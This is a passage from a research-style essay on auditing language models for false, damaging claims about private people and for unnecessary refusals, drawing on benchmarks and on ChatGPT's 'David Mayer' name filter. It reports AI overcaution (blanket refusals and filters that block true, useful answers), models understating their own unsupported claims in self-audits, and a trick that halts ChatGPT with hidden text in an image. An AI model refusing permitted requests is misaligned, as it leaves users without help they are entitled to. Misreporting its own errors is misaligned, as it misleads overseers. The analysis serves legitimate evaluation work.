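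Doing better than rival models doesn't show that false accusations are rare, though it is a sensible reason to release an open model if people would otherwise use a worse one. Xu and colleagues don't publish the prompts, the number of names they tried, or any failure rates, so "almost always" could mean 95% or 99.9%. They offer a fuller report on request.

The defamation test also can't distinguish a model that follows the graded rule from one that is generally reluctant to answer. It doesn't check whether models still state true and useful facts about private people, so a model that refused every question about them would pass. During training, both Apertus models' refusals on a separate set of mostly harmless requests rose from under 4% to over 67%.

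Anyone can retrain an open model, which may remove its refusals. In tests that assume a malicious user, the team also examined copies whose refusals it had deliberately removed, but the defamation test was not one of these tests. A company that builds a product on a modified Apertus would have to rerun the defamation test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a comparable test of their current models.

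### Older tests of facts about people

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a model-written biography into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The researchers grouped the biographies' subjects by how rarely they appear in text. The share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from about 80% for the best-known people to about 16% for the most obscure. This was good early evidence that accuracy is lower for less prominent people, but even the most obscure subjects had a Wikipedia article. FActScore also gave a perfect score to the biography that merged two men called Dick Hanley.

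OpenAI's PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. In the company's April 2025 system card (the report that accompanies a new model), o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% and the smaller o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 made more claims overall than o1, so it gave more correct answers as well as more false ones.

These results come from models that are now long out of date. Newer tests such as AA-Omniscience and HalluLens measure abstention across many subjects rather than focusing on people. The Apertus team ran HalluLens alongside its own test, and the results suggest that an audit should ask about real entities as well as invented ones. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model declined 87% of questions about invented entities, up from 27% for its predecessor. But on questions about real entities, it answered 71.5% wrongly and declined only 13%, so it abstained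 on about one in six of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

HalluLens also includes invented entities whose names mix elements of real ones, and the model declined only 38% of questions about them. Its invented entities are mostly things such as medicines and businesses, so the figures for people may differ. But this result fits the earlier evidence that models guess most when a name is half-familiar. An audit that used only unfamiliar, made-up names would probably make a model look much safer than it is.

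### Testing against a published specification

An auditor can start from the developer's own rules instead of a particular harm. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this with an early version of Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec, and the rules for Google's older Sparrow chatbot. They divided the three documents into 118 statements and had a model write 20 prompts to test each one. Sixteen models answered the prompts, and other models judged whether the answers complied.

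Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 74% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64% of the time. The study's figure of "compliance gaps of up to 20%" is the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates, not the share of answers that broke the rules, which was 36% for Gemini. The comparison is rough because each developer's model had a different set of rules to follow.

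Some of the failures were errors by the judges. OpenAI's specification told models to give only generic advice in an emergency, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. When a user asked how to resuscitate an unconscious friend by a pool, the judges marked three models as non-compliant for giving detailed instructions. People struggled too. Three of them labelled the same 60 answers, and their agreement was little better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to most of the answers being compliant, which lowers the agreement statistic even when people mostly give the same label.

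SpecEval covers privacy, which was a rule in the first version of the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. SpecEval also covers avoiding errors and expressing uncertainty, but none of its categories concerns how much evidence a damaging claim needs. One published prompt involves a named marketing manager, but it asks for help tricking him with a fake job application, so it tests whether the model refuses to assist a fraud.

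OpenAI has since released its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

The prompts cover every section on text conversations, so they should include privacy, but the description doesn't mention any test of damaging claims about private people. Two or three prompts would be far too few anyway. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, partly because they don't weight the prompts by importance.

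An auditor also has to say which version of a specification the model should follow. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, so a model may fail a new clause because its training does not yet reflect it.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan proposes that system cards report a test for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there isn't one. A developer that included the graded rule in its specification would then have to show how well its models followed it. Chan adds that outsiders may not know how much the difference between a score of 95% and 98% matters, and that pressure to score well could lead developers to write vaguer rules. For the graded rule, separate results for each level of harm and prominence would be easier to interpret than one overall percentage.

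### A grid of matched cases

An audit of the graded rule can use matched cases like those in the proposed training set. The auditor could start with three claims of increasing harm: that someone started their current job in 2019, that an employer sacked them for poor work, and that a court convicted them of fraud. Pairing each claim with a baker, a town councillor and a government minister would give nine combinations.

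The quality of the evidence has to be the same across all nine. If a court judgment supports the minister's conviction and an anonymous forum post supports the baker's, a model that states only the minister's might be judging the sources and ignoring prominence. The auditor should therefore write one document and change only the name, the role and the claim.

The auditor can then repeat the nine combinations with different evidence:

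- no document at all;
- an anonymous rumour;
- a record with a 90% chance of being about this person;
- a record that settles the matter.

This makes 36 combinations, and 100 cases of each would take 3,600 prompts.

As in the training set, the cases need both true and false claims, with more true ones where the evidence is stronger. Auditors can then check whether the model is still useful and whether it accuses innocent people. The cases without a document should include invented names, because any specific detail the model offers about someone who doesn't exist must be made up. Some prompts should also take an accusation for granted, as the Apertus lawsuit prompts did.

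For the councillor and the minister, half the claims should be about their public role and half about their private life. The model should treat the two kinds of claims differently only if the developer lowered the evidence threshold for claims about public roles.

### Telling the rule from a habit of refusing

The table gives invented figures for how often four imaginary models state a claim about a baker when asked directly. The example uses thresholds of 75% for a job title and 99% for a fraud conviction.

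| Model | Job title, 90% likely | Conviction, 90% likely | Job title, 99.5% likely | Conviction, 99.5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses most questions about people | 5% | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Ignores harm | 92% | 91% | 99% | 98% |
| Avoids crime as a topic | 92% | 2% | 99% | 3% |
| Follows the graded rule | 92% | 2% | 99% | 96% |

An audit that counted only false accusations would rate three of these models as about equally safe. Questions about job titles identify the model that refuses most questions. The model that avoids crime as a topic is harder to detect, because it behaves like the rule-following model unless the evidence for a conviction is strong. The audit therefore needs to include well-supported accusations as well as weakly supported ones.

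When the evidence is equally strong, the share of claims a model states should fall, or at least not rise, as the harm increases. The auditor should also check this case by case. If a model withholds a baker's job title but states his conviction on equally good evidence, it is demanding stronger evidence for the less harmful claim, which is the reverse of the rule. Moon's consistency check tested for the same kind of reversal when the threshold changed, and an auditor can apply it to harm.

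A few reversals may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it states 90% of job titles and 10% of convictions, and the two vary independently, it will state the conviction but not the job title in about 1% of matched pairs. If it states each half the time, that will happen in 25% of pairs. Asking every question several times will show whether a reversal is accidental. Each prompt should ask for its claim directly, since a model writing an open-ended biography might leave out a job title because it seemed unimportant.

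### How many prompts an audit needs

Testing 100 cases per combination is enough to find the pattern in the table. The margin of error on each percentage is then at most about 10 points, which is small enough to tell 2% from 92%. Showing that a model almost never makes a harmful false claim takes many more cases.

Suppose a model makes such a claim in a fraction *p* of its answers. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An auditor who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives approximately

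n = 3/p

If a model answers 300 prompts without a harmful falsehood, an auditor can conclude only that its rate of harmful falsehoods is probably below 1%. To conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 answers with no harmful falsehoods, or about 47,000 if exactly one answer contains one.

If a popular chatbot answered a million questions a day about private people, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 harmful falsehoods a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100.

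The formula assumes that each prompt is a separate test, which is rarely true. An auditor might reach 30,000 prompts by asking about 300 people in 100 different wordings. But a model that confuses one of those people with a criminal may do so in most of the 100 wordings, and one that recognises nothing about another person may decline all 100. Adding names is therefore usually better than adding wordings. Statisticians correct for this using the correlation between answers about the same person. If that correlation is only 0.1, the 30,000 prompts give about as much information as 2,750 independent ones, and a clean result shows a rate below roughly 1 in 900.

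Averages can also hide failures. If a model makes harmful false claims in 5% of its Serbian answers and none in four other languages, its average rate across the five is 1%. The auditor should report each language separately, but testing all five against a strict limit would take 150,000 prompts. It makes sense to use the largest samples for grave accusations against private people, where a rare failure does the most damage, and a few hundred prompts for job titles.

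Running this many prompts doesn't have to be expensive. Ahmed and colleagues generated nearly 38,000 answers for about $60, though a leading model that searches the web would cost more. Most of the money would probably go to paying people to read the answers.

A failure rate also applies only to the kind of prompt the auditor used. Auditors find weaknesses faster with prompts written to provoke accusations, but those prompts don't show how often ordinary users will encounter a weakness. Chan notes that tests can miss problems that appear only in very long conversations, and that models are getting better at recognising their situation, which could make their ordinary behaviour harder to observe. An audit should therefore include ordinary questions and long conversations as well as hostile prompts, with separate results for each.

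### Grading answers about unknown people

With thousands of answers, the auditor will need a model to grade most of them. As in training, the grader can't verify claims about a baker by itself, and letting it search would not solve the problem. It might mark a true conviction as false because it found no source. Having it accept any claim that no source contradicted would make it accept invented crimes. For the matched cases, the auditor can give the grader a list of the true claims to compare with each answer. The grader also needs clear instructions for indirect accusations, such as a refusal to discuss "his criminal record".

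Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, used this kind of grading to study what models assume about their users. They wrote or collected 150 user profiles, gave 12 models three facts from each, and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the three facts supported each claim. A person separately judged 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

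Every model made unsupported claims, at rates of 35% to 49%. The rate depended heavily on the task, averaging 27% for gifts, 48% for letters of recommendation and 58% for descriptions of the user's home. These were fairly mild claims about users, so the rates don't apply to accusations against other people. But they suggest that direct questions alone could miss many unsupported claims, and that auditors should also ask models for profiles and reference letters.

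The models also checked their own answers for unsupported claims. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rated 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge rated 49% that way. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rated 58% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge rated 43% that way. Models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, with a correlation of −0.60 across the 12 models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.90 to slightly above zero, but these results show no sign that a model with a low self-reported error rate is a safer choice.

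The self-audits were more useful within a single model. In nine of the 12 models, they distinguished an answer with more unsupported claims than usual from one with fewer at least 75% of the time. An auditor could therefore use a model's self-audits to decide which of its answers people should read first. Someone with access to the model's weights could also use a detector like the one Xu and colleagues report, which ranks a hallucination above a correct statement about 90% of the time, based on the smaller Apertus model's internal activity.

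Even a good grader makes mistakes that matter when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 answers, so people need to check every flagged answer. If it misses 20% of harmful falsehoods, the auditor needs 37,500 prompts with no failures found, instead of 30,000, to support the same upper limit on the rate of harmful falsehoods.

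The auditor can estimate how many failures the audit misses by planting known failures among the answers. Guo and Wolfe did something similar. They wrote compliant and non-compliant answers, had people label them, and checked that their grader's verdicts matched the labels. For the graded rule, the planted answers should include difficult cases, such as a hedged accusation, a real conviction attributed to someone with the same name, and a statement that clears one person by blaming another.

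### Search on and off

A model may behave quite differently with web search than without it. An audit without search mainly tests whether the model invents things from memory, while an audit with search tests whether it reads pages correctly and matches them to the right person.

The auditor should test the model with and without search whenever users or other developers can get both versions. A model with search may answer without using it, or the search may fail, so the auditor should record whether a search took place.

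Live search makes results hard to repeat because pages change and a search engine may return different ones the next day. For the matched cases, giving the model a fixed set of saved pages through its usual search tool works better. A smaller test with live search can then check whether the model finds suitable pages by itself. The auditor should save what the model retrieves, so that others can later tell whether it misread a page or repeated an accusation that was there.

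### Volunteers and invented people

Testing a model on real private people without their permission could harm them. The audit may produce thousands of false accusations against them, which a leak could spread. If the auditor published the prompts and answers, search engines might index them and future models might train on them. Asking a chatbot about these people may also send their details to the company that runs it.

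Researchers have mostly avoided this. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested how models judge people from incomplete information, using public figures' names and control names. Some of its texts gave public figures false profiles, which the researchers used only as test inputs. They checked the control names against Wikidata to exclude anyone notable and collected no personal data from private people.

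Invented people suit most of an audit because the auditor can create as many as the sample size requires and accuse them of anything. Checking a name against Wikidata doesn't show that nobody has it, because most private people aren't listed there. A common name will belong to someone, but the model may infer from a very unusual name that the person isn't real. A sensible compromise is to use ordinary names with invented towns and employers, and to keep the answers private.

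Public figures are harder to invent. A model probably knows who the ministers of France are, so an invented minister may need an invented country, which makes it obvious that the case is a test. The auditor can add some real politicians but should limit these cases to well-documented facts, including convictions that courts have confirmed. A model may state these facts from memory, so these cases can't replace the matched documents.

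Testing with volunteers better shows how a model treats real people who have little about them online, including those with half-familiar names. Volunteers can also recognise falsehoods that nobody else could check. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared an AI-written memoir of its author's life with her records and confirmed that the memoir's claims about her medical treatment were false. Auditing herself could have biased the results, so she set the grading rules before counting and recorded the evidence for each verdict.

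Volunteers for an audit may be easier to find online than most people. Few will disclose an old conviction, so a volunteer study is a poor way to test how a model handles true but damaging claims. The prompts should not ask about volunteers' relatives or namesakes, who have not agreed to take part. The auditor should warn volunteers beforehand that a model may accuse them of something terrible, and should let them withdraw and have their data deleted. If the model made no false accusations against 300 volunteers, the auditor could conclude only that it probably falsely accuses fewer than 1% of such people under the same conditions.

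The best audit would use invented people for the matched cases and the 30,000-prompt sample, then ask the model a smaller set of the same questions about real volunteers. If the model declined to guess about 95% of the invented people but only 70% of the volunteers, the large sample would understate the danger to real people, and the developer should not rely on it.

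## Measuring and limiting unnecessary refusals

Withholding a true claim about a private person usually harms the person who asked. A homeowner may pay a deposit to a roofer without learning that his licence has lapsed. Someone meeting a stranger from a dating app may not hear about a conviction for assault, and a tenant may not find out how a locally powerful landlord handles deposits. Almost everyone a small-town reporter writes about is a private person, so a model that avoids discussing private people is nearly useless to that reporter.

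A worker who wants to complain about a manager needs help putting incidents in order, and a refusal leaves the worker to do it alone. Refusals do more harm to someone trying to correct a rumour about themselves. A model that won't discuss that person can't tell anyone the rumour is false, even though its caution should protect them.

No published user study appears to have measured these losses. The best-documented case is a filter that made ChatGPT stop at certain names.

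### The filter on names

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not say "David Mayer". It would start to answer, delete what it had written and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, as did asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect.

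Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the filter to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed it. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica's reporters found that ChatGPT stopped altogether at his name.

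The list also included David Faber, a television anchor, and Guido Scorza, an Italian lawyer who tests data protection rules on himself. OpenAI's reasons for choosing these names are partly conjecture. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him, but Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* found no such complaint from Zittrain. Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI at the time, was not on the list.

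The filter matched a string of letters, so it treated everyone with the same name the same way. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer could not get help sorting a class list. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer prompted the filter, if any did. One candidate was a historian who died in 2023. Officials had once confused him with a Chechen terrorist who used the name as an alias.

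The filter blocked true statements as well as false ones. Someone who had heard that Hood went to prison could not use ChatGPT to learn that he was the whistleblower. The filter also did not cover OpenAI's API, through which other companies build products on the same models. Anyone could also misuse it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped for no reason the user could see.

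Most of the people on the list were well known enough to get OpenAI's attention. A private person would have had little chance of being added, but could easily suffer from sharing a name with someone on the list.

OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" in early December 2024 and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still triggered an error. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, wrote that people researching him had been getting the error for more than a year. The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) suggested in an April article that ChatGPT still would not name him. No later report appears to show whether OpenAI has removed the filter.

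### From XSTest to the 2026 tests

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model safe requests that look dangerous and counting how many it declines. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe ones to catch models that answer everything. They sorted replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions.

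Two of the ten types of safe question concern privacy, but one is about public figures and the other about fictional characters, so neither involves a real private person. Llama 2 refused to say where Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had his office. Röttger and colleagues think it refused because of what the question asked for, without taking into account whom it was about. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the privacy questions about fictional characters, such as one about James Bond's social security number, but answered nearly all the other safe questions.

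OR-Bench followed in 2024 with many more prompts in ten sensitive categories. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the OR-Bench grader labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran these and newer tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The table shows how often the models themselves refused benign prompts.

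| Test | Prompts | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer shows differences between these models. The harder tests still do, but their prompts are unusually likely to provoke refusals, so ordinary users will see far fewer refusals than these tests record.

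Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 declined 6.2% of the prompts, and a classifier run by Anthropic blocked another 17.4%. Retraining the model would not have unblocked those prompts. An audit should count both kinds of refusal, as *RefusalBench* (2026) does for questions about biology, because the user gets no answer either way.

Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help" is also an unreliable way to measure refusals. Jordan found that this method gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini across all prompts, including harmful ones, while two AI judges put it at 20.9%. The model often opened with a refusal and then answered.

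Models sometimes give little information without refusing. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) checks descriptions of political figures for omissions as well as refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit from implicit non-compliance. *Self-CTRL* (2026) counts a partial refusal as compliance because the model has engaged with the request.

None of these labels quite fits the graded rule, under which a partial answer may be the best one. A model does well if it describes a baker's shop and leaves out an unsupported claim of a conviction, but it fails if a lender asks about a conviction that a court record clearly confirms and it leaves that out. A developer should therefore count how often the model withheld claims whose evidence met the threshold. The audit's matched cases make this possible.

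Prompt wording also affects the results. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates benign questions, mostly 8 to 15 words long, and tells the generator to avoid explanations such as "for my thesis". Real users rarely explain why they are asking, so a test whose prompts gave good reasons would make a model look more helpful than it is. None of these tests appears to measure refusals of ordinary questions about real private people.

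### Requests that look like defamation

A useful source of test cases is Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, whose 30 defamation scenarios include several that an overcautious model might refuse:

- a Glassdoor review of a toxic workplace;
- a public disclosure of corporate misconduct;
- a tenants' union flyer claiming that a landlord falsified lead-test results;
- a retraction after a neighbourhood newsletter named the wrong burglary suspect.

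A model following the graded rule can help the reviewer describe what happened at work and help the whistleblower separate what the documents show from what they suggest. If the tenants have a laboratory result that contradicts the landlord's certificate, the model can include both figures in their flyer without claiming that he forged anything. It can also write the retraction, since refusing would leave a false accusation uncorrected.

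Other scenarios in the set deserve more caution, such as a campaign robocall that uses leaked sealed records to accuse a judicial candidate of domestic violence.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can identify broken rules, not whether chatbots refuse these requests. They gave models invented conversations and a list of rules, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, identified exactly the right set in 54% of cases with the simplest lists and 13% with the hardest. This is a strict measure, since a typical case had five or six broken rules, but it is relevant to any plan to have a separate program check a model's drafts.

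When GPT-5.5 checked replies against rules, it often matched words without checking what the sentence meant. One rule forbade suggesting that an AI could qualify as a paper's co-author because of how much it wrote. A chatbot mentioned that some people might argue this and then rejected the argument, but GPT-5.5 still flagged the reply. A program checking claims about people could similarly flag "the court cleared her of fraud" because it contains the word "fraud", and delete a sentence that helps her.

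Judging one rule at a time helped smaller models considerably. The average match score of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. GPT-5.5 declined the judging task in 7.9% of cases, so a developer has to decide what happens to a draft when the checker returns no verdict.

### Three policies on 1,000 questions

Suppose users ask a well-calibrated model 1,000 questions about private people, each calling for one claim. In 800 cases the claim is minor, such as a job title, and in 200 it is damaging, such as a conviction.

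| Probability that the claim is true | Minor claims | Damaging claims |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 200 | 40 |
| 96% | 100 | 25 |
| 90% | 250 | 20 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 150 | 65 |

The next table compares a flat 50% threshold, a flat 95% threshold, and a graded rule that requires 75% for minor claims and 99% for damaging ones. A useful answer is lost when the model withholds a true claim. The numbers are averages, so some are fractions.

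| Policy | Useful minor answers lost | Useful damaging answers lost | Total lost | Damaging falsehoods stated | Minor falsehoods stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 50% | 30 | 13 | 43 | 23.2 | 70 |
| Flat 95% | 315 | 61 | 376 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Graded rule | 90 | 85 | 175 | 0.2 | 30 |

Compared with the flat 50% threshold, the graded rule loses 132 more useful answers but prevents 23 damaging falsehoods. Ignoring minor errors, it is the better policy if one damaging falsehood does more than about six times as much harm as one lost useful answer.

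The graded rule also loses fewer answers overall and allows fewer damaging falsehoods than the flat 95% threshold. But it withholds 24 more true damaging claims to prevent one false claim. If a developer thinks a false accusation is less than 24 times as harmful as a missing warning, a 99% threshold is too strict for these claims.

The graded rule saves useful answers mainly on minor claims, so the flat 95% threshold would lose fewer answers in total if fewer than about 30% of the questions were about minor claims.

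The graded rule also depends on the model correctly identifying damaging claims. When the model misclassifies one as minor, it applies the 75% threshold. If it misclassified more than a third of damaging claims, the graded rule would produce more damaging falsehoods than the flat 95% threshold.

Poor calibration would hurt all three policies. If only 90% of the damaging claims at 99.5% confidence were true, the graded rule would produce 4 damaging falsehoods instead of 0.2. The policies would still rank in the same order, because both flat thresholds also let those claims through.

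### Losing fewer answers at the same standard

**A model should withhold the claim and still give the rest of the answer.** The graded rule blocks 410 of the 1,000 claims in the example. If each of those answers also contained four true and harmless facts, refusing to answer at all would withhold another 1,640 facts. But leaving out a claim can mislead the reader, so the model has to say what it could not confirm.

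**Models should work freely with documents the user supplies.** They can summarize a court filing for a reporter, or turn a worker's diary of incidents into a complaint, without asserting that either is true. But the document may be forged, or the user may want to spread it. One SafePyramid scenario involves translating a witness statement for a crowdfunding page that accuses a former partner of abuse. The model can translate the statement faithfully for a lawyer, but should be more careful about helping to publish it to strangers as fact.

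**Models should search before declining.** In the example, checking a register that settled the 25 damaging claims at 96% would let the model state the 24 true ones and show that the other is false. But searching can threaten privacy. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the risk that models will combine scattered public traces of a person into a profile. A model checking an electrician's licence should look up the licence, but not the electrician's address or family. Searching also can't answer questions that depend on closed records.

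A blanket ban on searching for personal information would block legitimate requests. In one prompt in *Self-CTRL*, a user worried about their own online footprint asks which services collect old addresses and phone numbers. Refusing would make it harder for that user to get the information removed.

**When a model refuses, it should say what evidence would change its reply.** If it says "I could check this with a licence number", the user knows what to provide, whereas ChatGPT's error message about David Mayer included no reason or next step. A user with a grudge might invent the missing evidence, so the model should check a number against the register itself and attribute anything it can't check to the user. This approach fails when a classifier blocks the request before the model can reply, unless the developer writes a useful message for that case.

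### Who gets the extra caution

Models are likely to withhold more true answers about people with common names. In the dentist's case, a matching town raised the probability to 87% when three other dentists shared her name. With nineteen namesakes, the same match would give only about 51%, too low even for a minor claim. An honest electrician with a common name could lose work because a model can't confirm a licence that it would readily confirm for someone with a rare name. Asking for a licence number mostly solves this, but only if the customer gets it.

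Some people may get too little caution. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models can fail to recognise human names in ambiguous text. A checker that looks for names first might miss an accusation against someone called Rose Field.

Language could affect both unnecessary refusals and false accusations. Where little text exists about a person, a model will find fewer sources and withhold more true claims. But the Apertus models were also worse at rejecting an invented lawsuit in Serbian than in the other languages tested, so the same person could face more false accusations too. No published test appears to have measured both effects together.

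Evidence from older models suggests that nationality and religion also affect how often models refuse. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that requests about Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates of any nationality in every model, while requests about Americans, Canadians and French people had some of the lowest. It studied groups, so the pattern may differ for named individuals. Some of the refusals may also have been justified.

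Who is asking can also affect whether a model refuses. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models a persona in the prompt and found that false refusals averaged 14.7% on a task judging offensiveness but 1.4% on a logical inference task. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added user biographies to prompts on political topics. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. In two Llama models, refusal rates varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's stated ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education.

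An auditor can test for unequal refusals with matched cases that differ only in the subject's name, the language or the user's biography. If a model needlessly withholds 15% of well-supported claims about one group and 10% about another, the auditor needs about 700 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
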